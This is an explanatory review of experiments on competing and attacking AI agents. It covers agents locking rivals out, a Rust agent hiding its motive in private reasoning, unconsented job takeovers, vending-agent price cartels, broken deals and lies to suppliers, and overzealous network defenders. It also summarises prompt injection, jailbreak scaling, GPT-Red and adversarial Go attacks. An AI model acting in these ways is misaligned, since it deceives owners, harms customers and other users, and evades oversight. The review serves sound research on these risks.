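Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The rest never settled. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two older models, ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce.

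The agents that made peace had worked out that their rivals were following different instructions and were not hostile. They removed their malicious code, left written apologies and asked for a human to decide. Fearon attributes some wars to private information, which can lead rivals to misjudge each other's strength. These agents had earlier made a similar mistake about each other's aims.

The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look gentler than it was, because in some runs one agent won by locking the others out before it restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic writes that its Mythos models often succeeded in such lockouts, and that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also use force faster. A temporary lockout did no harm in a test, but it could be expensive if the program were a shop's payment system.

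Some truces also favored one side. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed that the fastest version of the program would win. In one, the agent working in Rust noted in its private reasoning that Rust would probably win, and that it should avoid appearing to have chosen speed for that reason. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and stopped following their owners' instructions.

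A fair draw would have given each agent a one-in-three chance, but the speed test gave the Rust agent much better odds. The owner who wanted TypeScript may have had a reason that a speed test ignores, such as staff who already knew the language. The losing agents could have asked their owners before agreeing. The outcome comes close to exploitation, because the Rust agent gained from the others' readiness to accept a test that looked neutral. The agents were copies of the same model, so proposing the rules may be enough for one agent to get the better of another, even without any advantage in ability.

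The three agents were equally capable and no run mixed models, so the experiment can't show whether a weaker agent would have lost. When one agent won by force, it was probably because of timing or chance. A truce needs every agent's consent, so in a mixed run, an agent running on Mythos 5 might not get one from two agents running on Opus 4.6. Agents from different companies would also rarely have the same access rights.

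### The cost of giving everyone a separate agent

Agents can damage a shared resource without meaning to harm anyone. Reid and colleagues give the example of several agents drawing on one prepaid allowance for a software service. Each agent does its own job best by using the allowance freely, so the allowance runs out. An agent told to hold back gets less than the others. Anthropic saw an extreme case when it asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

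*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured how much worse groups do when each user has a separate agent than when a single agent serves everyone. It tested five models in 77 scenarios across four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers sharing a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline, urgent patients needing appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups sharing a food order or a booking. The separate agents could message each other.

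| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Code queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

The budget and queue figures are shares of the value that the best possible plan would have produced. The clinic figures are the proportion of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving a displaced patient stranded. In the shared orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

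Much of this loss came from miscoordination rather than conflict. In the budget setting, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the shared orders, the special request had almost always been sent to the agent that paid, but that agent had received it before paying only 47% to 67% of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed Opus 5 orders with software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they repeated the orders unchanged.

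In the budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. An AI judge decided which cases lacked consent, and the researchers did not check its decisions against human judgments.

Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, because the score is the total value of everyone's finished work. Stopping a trivial job to make room for an important one raises that total, although the owner of the trivial job loses out. If an Opus 5 agent shared a budget with agents that stop other people's jobs, its owner might lose a lot because of its restraint, however capable the model is. The study did not test this, since all the agents in a team ran on the same model.

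The single agent also had the advantage of seeing every request and being able to sacrifice one user's work for another's. Owners with opposing interests, such as two firms competing for the same supplies, would not want to give one agent that power. But teams of four and eight did better than the single agent, without merging, when the researchers added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank the work by value. In the clinic, more precise instructions raised the teams to 95% with Opus 5 and 92% with Sonnet 5, well above the single agent's results.

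The problem persisted with more capable models. Opus 5 teams outperformed Sonnet 5 teams in every row of the table but fell further behind the single agent in the budget setting and the clinic. When patients' information arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the five models as a single agent (93%) but dropped the most with separate agents, to 57%.

### When every agent makes the same choice

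Agents that run on the same model tend to behave alike, which can leave part of a resource idle while they crowd into the rest. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between two places to run a job. One place could complete six jobs and the other two. When the agents saw a record of success at the larger place, all nine chose it in all 24 trials. Each time, six jobs finished, three did not, and the smaller place went unused. Without the record, agents chose the smaller place more than four-fifths of the time.

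Anthropic had copies of one model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does. Although the copies could talk to each other, settling on the same strategy did not help them cooperate, and they all betrayed each other at the same time.

Variety can also make matters worse, according to *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026). Seven very small language models competed for a limited resource, such as a few charging points for electric cars. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back. If the resource could serve all the agents that tried, they each gained a point and the others each lost one. If too many tried, they each lost a point and the others each gained one. The agents could see how many had tried in recent rounds but not how many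 the resource could serve.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication. At the lowest level, identical agents chose at random. Higher levels used different models, let agents adjust their behaviour after each result and, at the top, let them form groups. When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, the random choosers overloaded it least. When it could serve more than about 60% of them, the two most sophisticated levels almost never overloaded it. These results suggest that seven cars sharing two charging points should all run the same simple software that chooses at random, but with five charging points they should run different models that learn.

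The difference was greatest when only one agent could use the resource. The most sophisticated group overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, whereas agents choosing at random would overload it in about 26%. Yet some agents in the sophisticated group won 84% of the time. These agents followed their own model's forecast of demand, and to win that often they must have mostly stayed off the resource while the others tried to use it. An owner could be happy with such an agent even though the system almost always failed.

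However, Johnson set the random choosers' odds of trying at exactly the capacity divided by the number of agents. The other agents never had this information, which may explain part of the random choosers' success. "Sophistication" here meant variety, learning and grouping, which are different from general ability. The largest model had 410 million parameters and only predicted the next number in a list. Johnson cites a test by Mori and colleagues in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same game, and the more capable models did worse. But both results are about groups, so neither shows what happens to a weak agent among strong ones.

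### Rival vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena puts different models against each other. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents at running businesses, built it as a competitive version of Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which one agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, keep the machine stocked and set prices. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location, where customers almost always buy the cheapest drink. The agents can also email and trade with each other.

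The rankings do not closely follow general ability. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in April 2026, although Opus 4.7 had the best results in the single-player version. In May, the newer Opus 4.8 lost to both, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Yet Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on nearly all the capability tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In June, the even newer Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but that contest had only five runs, so chance may have affected the order.

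Opus 4.8 lost partly because others took advantage of it. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 also talked honest suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 made other mistakes that didn't involve counterparties, such as often leaving its machine mostly empty or charging far more for a Coke than its rivals did.

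It also did worse when it reasoned for longer. These are the final balances in the single-player version at two settings for reasoning effort.

| Model | Maximum effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 filled its limited working memory with its own reasoning and had to condense its notes more often, losing details each time. This may explain some of the gap at maximum effort, but Opus 4.8 was also well behind at the lower setting.

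### Training an agent to resist being cheated

Anthropic attributes part of the difference to a change in training. Opus 4.7's training included practice in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic then found that this practice had contributed to misconduct, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8's training. Opus 4.8 behaved better in the simulation, but it was easier to scam and negotiated worse deals.

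Other misconduct besides dishonesty accompanied the better results. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these, Opus 4.8 engaged only in price-fixing, and did so less often. It also threatened price wars against agents that broke an agreed price. In one message, it warned a rival that Opus 4.8 and an ally had much deeper reserves and that the rival would run out of money first.

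There is only fairly weak evidence that an owner must choose between an agent that others can cheat and one that cheats others. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differ in many ways besides this training, so comparing them can't establish how much of the change it caused. GPT-5.5 is a counterexample. It finished ahead of Claude models in three Arena contests, and it never accepted an offer to fix prices in the one contest for which Andon Labs describes every model's response to collusion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called its tactics clean, but he has an obvious interest in saying so.

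*Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that Opus 5 outperformed Opus 4.8, with a record average balance of $11,182. Some of the earlier misconduct also returned. TechFeed reports that in a July contest with GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. After breaking a deal with Kimi K3, Opus 5 concealed the breach for a week while it and GPT-5.6 Sol undercut Kimi K3's prices. It also told suppliers about better offers that did not exist, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Five days before Andon Labs published these results, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be correct, because Anthropic's tests mostly cover other situations, and a contest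 for money may bring out conduct that those tests don't.

The models may also have behaved worse because they knew nobody would suffer. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 often recognised that they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 used this to justify leaving customers unpaid. Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a test from a real business.

### Who pays when sellers agree

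Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of how GPT-5.6 Sol broke one of its agreements. All three agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its price to $2.14. Suppose there were 300 customers. If the three machines shared them equally at $2.15, each would make $65. At $2.14, Sol could sell to nearly all of them and make about $192 before its rivals reacted.

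Sol exploited its rivals' trust, but the agreement itself was at the customers' expense. If the sellers had competed freely, the price could have fallen towards $1.50, so a floor of $2.15 would cost each customer up to 65 cents more a bottle. The customers have no part in the negotiation and may never learn of it. In an earlier contest, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism. In another, Opus 4.8 raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after agreeing to collude. Customers do better when such agreements collapse, and in that respect a price war between agents differs from a fight over a server.

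How readily agents collude varies from model to model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, and Opus 4.8 accepted. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to collude. In one of the runs in which Fable 5 considered proposing price-fixing, it had earlier called the practice unethical and illegal, but then reasoned that an agreement could pass as "market stabilization".

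Agents can keep prices high without discussing them. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same amount, and told them to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct means of communication, the agents watched a public list of prices and matched each other to the penny. Even a very capable shopper's agent could compare every seller on that list and find no better price.

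## Experiments in which one agent attacks or deceives another

An agent can also lose because another agent lies to it, plants instructions in what it reads, or breaks into its computer, even if it strikes no bad bargain and shares nothing with its opponent. Researchers have tested all three, sometimes with a strong model against a weak one. The "turf war", by contrast, was between copies of the same model.

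### Spotting a liar

In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, a listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on reports from four scouts, which were scripts rather than AI models. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

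Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" drops the liar's reports as soon as two other scouts have contradicted them. Suppose traffic really moves at 30 km/h on one road and 40 km/h on another. If three scouts report 30 for the first road and the liar reports 90, the average is 45, so a listener that trusts everyone takes the slower road, while one that has dropped the liar takes the faster road.

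The more often the scout lied, the less accurate the routing decisions became. Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the smaller, cheaper Sonnet models fell to 62%. Over fifteen decisions, Mythos 5 would make about two mistakes and a Sonnet model about six. Newer models generally came closer to the policy that learns who lies.

So weaker models were easier to deceive, at least among one company's models. The test can't show whether a more capable liar would have done more damage, because the liar was always a script. Anthropic also writes that every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but doesn't act on this unless prompted. So a one-sentence warning in the instructions might have helped the weaker models.

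Too much suspicion is also harmful. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two investments. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong choice, but each agent also had private facts that together pointed to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups running on other models. An agent instructed to distrust everyone would presumably do even worse.

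*Playing Along* (2026) found no such advantage for stronger models. Its defender, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, played along with an attacker while trying to steer it towards false beliefs. It fooled attackers using Gemini 3 Flash 36% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 42% of the time and GPT-5.4 51% of the time. Changing the attacker's tactics, for example by telling it to bluff, affected the results much more than changing its model. The researchers suggest unequal information as the reason. Anthropic's listener could check one scout against another, but a capable model may gain little from its ability if it has nothing to check a lie against.

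### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it has to tell the two apart. Prompt injection exploits the model's mistakes in telling them apart. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an owner who asks an agent to check for urgent emails. One message looks like marketing but contains an instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent complies, the owner sees nothing wrong with the summary and misses the deadline.

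Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts of this kind against 13 frontier models. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, its reply to the owner showed no sign of it. About 3% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and was only weakly related to general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was very capable but the easiest to attack. The attackers could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so an attacker without this information would probably succeed less often.

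Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *INFUSE*, which tested a wider range of models on long computing tasks with planted instructions. Across the 19 models, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-5.4, attack success rates ranged from 3% to 42%. Their correlation with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28, so the scores account for about 8% of the variation in attack success between models. With so few models, the real correlation could be anything from none to moderately strong.

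Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to fall for more attacks. This may be because a weak agent that gives up early reads less of the planted text. If so, a stronger agent is better at recognising attacks but also encounters more of them.

### How success varies with the capability gap

The clearest evidence that the capability gap matters comes from jailbreaks, in which an attacker tries to persuade a model to give harmful help that its maker trained it to refuse. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. They first undid the attackers' refusal training so that reluctance to attack would not distort the results.

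An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its MMLU-Pro score. As targets approached the score of the best attacker, success declined gradually, and once they passed it, success dropped steeply. For each target, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × gap

Here p is the attacker's success rate. The gap is the attacker's test score minus the target's, with both scores first transformed in the same way as p on the left-hand side. b measures how strongly the gap affects p, and a measures how easy that target is to attack. The equation is the contest function from conflict theory with a head start for one side.

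Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. Attackers' scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted success better than their scores in science and mathematics, so skill with people may matter more than technical skill in this kind of attack.

Jailbreaks differ from attacks on another owner's agent. The target of a jailbreak has to recognise a harmful request, whereas the target of a prompt injection has to notice that a request came from the wrong person, even though the request may be harmless in itself. This may be why general ability predicts resistance to jailbreaks better than resistance to prompt injection.

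Training a model specifically to attack others can also make it a stronger attacker, without starting from a more capable model. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 in this way. In one exercise, the trained attacker, GPT-Red, and the ordinary GPT-5.5 each tried to get test data out of a coding agent in ten different ways. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked.

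OpenAI's defending models improved too. GPT-Red succeeded less often against each newer model, and in under 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the low rate partly reflects practice against this attacker. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on kinds of attacks and tasks it had excluded from training, the model withstood between about 50% and 89% of the attacks.

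### The task can matter more than the defender

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack and defend in every combination, across 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could learn from each reply, while the defender started afresh every time. After 945 contests, they repeated two scenarios where the defenders had differed most, with 60 contests per defender. The figures are the attackers' success rates.

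| | Opus 4.6 defends | GPT-5.4 defends | Gemini 2.5 Pro defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 scenarios | 8% | 10% | 17% |
| Keeping a password secret | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Judging a paper despite false claims of authority | 0% | 2% | 43% |

Opus 4.6 had the best average score, though its lead over GPT-5.4 was too small to rank one above the other. It was also by far the worst at keeping a password. In one contest, it refused to reveal the password and then included it in an explanation of something else. An owner who chose a model by its average score could therefore pick the wrong one for the job.

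Attack success rates varied even more between scenarios than between defending models. In six of the 21 scenarios, no attack succeeded against any of the three models. When gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, was both attacker and defender, attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine.

The instructions and software around the model also mattered. Jain and colleagues held an open competition in which every entrant had to use gpt-oss-20b but could write both. The best and worst defences were 26.5 percentage points apart, and the best and worst attackers were 23.3 points apart. By comparison, the three frontier models differed by 9 points as defenders, though under somewhat different rules.

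### Attack and defence on a network

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI attacker does when another agent defends the network. They used several cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks on which security staff practise. Without a defender, the attacker succeeded in 41% to 100% of what it attempted, depending on the range. With a defender, they report, it succeeded in 0% to 55%.

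Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every test in the table below. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that a company can run on its own computers. In the first two rows, "flags" are markers the attacker had to find, and the defender could control every machine. In the other rows, the figures show how many machines the attacker took over completely.

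| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Company network | 11 machines | 6 machines | 11 machines |
| Two linked organisations | 16 machines | 0 | 0 |

The small model defended the first two networks as well as the frontier model did. As an attacker, it did far worse than Opus 4.6 and found none of the 164 flags. Fixing known weaknesses on machines one already controls seems to take much less ability than breaking into an unfamiliar network.

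The defenders sometimes won in ways that most owners couldn't accept. On the 30-machine network, they blocked so much traffic that nobody could reach the servers. This counted as a perfect defence in the experiment, but it would put an online shop out of business.

Defending the company network took more judgement. Opus 4.6 changed passwords across the network, which roughly tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of machines it took over from 11 to 6. The small model did not change the passwords, and four hours in, it locked itself out by changing the login settings on its own machine. The attacker took over as many machines as it would have with no defender.

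When the attacker targeted two linked organisations, both defenders kept it out, but the small model contributed little. It put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the ones under attack. Its defence succeeded mainly because strong passwords and limits on repeated logins were already in place.

The headline range of 0% to 55% excludes the small model's defeat on the company network, as well as trials in which a defender guarded only one machine and the attacker still found most of the flags. Even when defenders did well, they had the large advantages of a network map and administrators' passwords, plus a 30-minute head start in the company and two-organisation tests. The researchers tried each defence only once or a few times. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and the others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the last two networks in the table.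 However, they note that they wrote the defenders' instructions for Opus 4.6 and did not adapt them for the smaller model.

### Matches between rival models

Alias Robotics also staged matches in which two models had 20 minutes to break into each other's copies of a vulnerable service while repairing their own (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*). Across ten different services, the company's own model, alias1, beat GPT-5 on two, lost on four and drew on four. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won three, lost two and drew five.

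Before these matches, alias1 had scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on hacking tests. It solved 67% of a set of basic puzzles to GPT-5's 58%, and 31% of a harder set to GPT-5's 28%. GPT-5 still won more of the matches, so even tests in the same field did not reliably predict the winner. But the 4–2 result is weak evidence that GPT-5 was better, since two equally good sides would split six decisive matches at least that unevenly about two times in three. The many draws count against the idea that the stronger side almost always wins, at least when the two are close in ability.

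Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report a better result for alias1 from a second set of matches, in which each model ran in its own maker's agent software. In these matches, alias1 scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best agent. But they covered only two of the easiest services, and the ratio comes from comparing alias1's best scores from four matches with each rival's scores from one. On average, alias1 took about 70% of the available points and its nearest rivals took about 43%. Alias Robotics built alias1, the software it ran on and the services on which the agents competed.

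### Beating a superhuman Go program

The most extreme case of a weak player beating a strong one comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings strong enough to beat any human, but human amateurs could easily beat the new program.

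The attacking program beat the Go program KataGo by luring it into letting a large ring of its stones be surrounded and captured, a mistake a human would not make. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Having KataGo examine more positions helped only partly, as the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million before each move. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

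No single ranking of strength fits these results, because KataGo beats human professionals, the attacking program beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacking program.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences meant to repair this weakness. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had already added positions from the attack to its training. The improved version never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 92% of its games, using 8% of the defence's computing power. The second defence was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A new attacker beat the final defender in 81% of games, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, though it did worse when the defender searched further ahead. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with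 another, and the ring attack worked on that too.

Training KataGo against known attacks made it harder to beat, but not safe. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research, finding a new attack took more computing power than it had against the undefended KataGo. The 5% and 8% figures are consistent with this, because those attackers started from earlier ones instead of learning from scratch.

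### Practice, retries and preparation

The Go attackers could play as many games as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never changed. An attacker can practise in much the same way against any agent that runs on a public model. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red practise on a simulation of an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

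Practicing an attack on one model helps much less against another. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, 67% worked again on the same model but only 12% on a different one. An owner might therefore gain some protection by not revealing which model an agent uses, or by changing it occasionally.

Retries helped attackers even without practice beforehand. In the contests between frontier models, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round, compared with 8% to 17% over 15 rounds. Retries helped because attackers learned from their failures. In three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those that could not won none with the same number of attempts. Memory also helped defenders, cutting the attackers' success rate from 57% to 31% in a similar test.

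A more resistant model mostly forces an attacker to make more attempts. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the proportion of attempts that succeeded stayed roughly constant throughout. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 11 tries for a 63% chance of getting past Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 for the same chance against Claude Opus 4.5. A program could make all 200 attempts, even if a person might give up sooner. But retries don't make up for every gap in ability. In Panfilov and colleagues' study, attackers had up to 25 attempts at each request, and their success still dropped steeply once the target was more capable than they were.

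A defender's owner can also make attacks less likely to succeed by changing the agent's instructions. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph telling defenders to prefer the original task when later text contradicted it. Across six scenarios, the attackers' success rate fell from 41% to 26%. When the task was judging papers, attacks that relied on false authority stopped working altogether, but the added paragraph did not protect the password.

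A more basic weakness of filters that look for suspicious text is that attackers can see what gets through and adjust. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that the strongest defences instead restricted where an agent could get the details of an action. For example, an agent that can pay only the accounts on its owner's list can't send money to a stranger, even if an attacker deceives it.

Monitoring did less to make up for a weak model. In the test with two organisations, Opus 4.6 noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. On the company network, alias2-mini noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours, but alias2-mini then failed to work out a response. Monitoring even helped the attacker there, because Opus 4.6 had left the monitoring system on its default password and the attacker found the new passwords in the system's records. Monitoring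 may favour owners who already have the better model, since its usefulness depends on how well the agent responds to an alarm. Strong passwords and payment limits protect a weak agent as well as a strong one, provided that someone sets them up before the attack and the agent can't change them.

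## Trials with real owners, real goods and live accounts

In a simulation, the owner exists only in the prompt and can't say whether the agent did a good job. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real owners. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees at its San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them, from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. In two other trials from 2026, agents had access to live email accounts, files or private data, and researchers tried to turn the agents against their owners.

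### One market, run four times

Each employee had $100 to spend. In an interview of less than ten minutes, Claude asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for the agent. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's chat system, without asking their owners to approve anything.

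Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. Each participant kept the same goods and instructions in every run, so Anthropic could compare how the same person did with each model.

Only one run led to real exchanges, and every agent in it used Opus. That run produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The evidence about weaker agents, which used Haiku, comes from agreements that the owners judged but never carried out. The owners did not know which run was real until they had answered a survey.

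These are Anthropic's estimates of what an owner gained from having Opus instead of Haiku. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 5.7% |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
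| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 37.8% |

The median item sold for $12 and the average item for about $20, so the two price differences were a noticeable share of the price. Having Haiku as an agent cost a seller about 13% of the average price and a buyer about 12%. The estimates are imprecise, and the true difference for sellers could plausibly be anything from about 30 cents to $5.

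In the simulated consumer negotiations by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, weak selling agents lost far more than weak buying agents. In Anthropic's market, their losses were almost equal, perhaps because second-hand goods such as a broken folding bike have no retail price to guide a weak buying agent. The bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $35 when Haiku was. Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and a buyer talked it down. The opening prices differed by $20, two-thirds of the final $30 gap. This fits the simulated tournaments, where high opening prices also helped sellers.

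The number of deals may have mattered more than the prices. Across the four runs the agents made 782 deals, or nearly six per person in each run if purchases and sales both count, so two more deals is a big difference. Some of the Opus agents' extra deals may have been ones that Haiku agents would otherwise have made, rather than additional trades. The price estimates also cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding promising opportunities. That would also benefit their owners, but it is a different skill from bargaining.

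The widest price gap in the trial may partly reflect which items the agents happened to trade. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents used Opus. That $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic estimates when it compares prices for the same items.

### Tough instructions

Some participants asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, and others asked for hard bargaining. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the advantage shrank to about $1. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining paid 56 cents more than other buyers. Both differences could easily be chance.

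Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, but for buyers the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The 56-cent estimate is so uncertain that aggressive instructions could have saved buyers $3, about as much as a better model did. Participants also chose their own style, so the comparison was not randomised. The re-runs in Project Swap, Anthropic's later trial with books, support the conclusion better because Anthropic itself changed the models and the instructions.

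### Whether the weaker agents lost

Haiku's owners got worse terms and fewer deals, but on average they did not rate their deals as less fair. They scored fairness from 1 to 7, with 4 for a deal that favoured neither side and the two ends for deals that badly favoured one of them. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Participants rated the deals after seeing the results of all four runs, so the bike's owner could have seen that it sold for $65 in one run and $38 in another.

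Anthropic also asked people to rank the four bundles of things their agents had bought and sold. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 preferred the Haiku one. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer the same model's bundle for statistical significance, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus.

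For Anthropic, the "uncomfortable implication" is that people with worse agents might not realise they are worse off. These owners may not have noticed, or they may have cared less about a few dollars than about which items they got. Someone who wanted a bike may prefer a bundle with an overpriced bike to one without a bike. In either case, owners may not be unhappy enough with a weak agent to replace it.

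The weaker agent therefore lost only in a limited sense. Suppose the bike's owner would have accepted $30. Compared with keeping the broken bike, the owner would have been $35 better off selling it for $65 and $8 better off selling it for $38. At $38, most of the gain would have gone to the buyer, but nobody would have driven the seller out of the market or taken something the seller wanted to keep.

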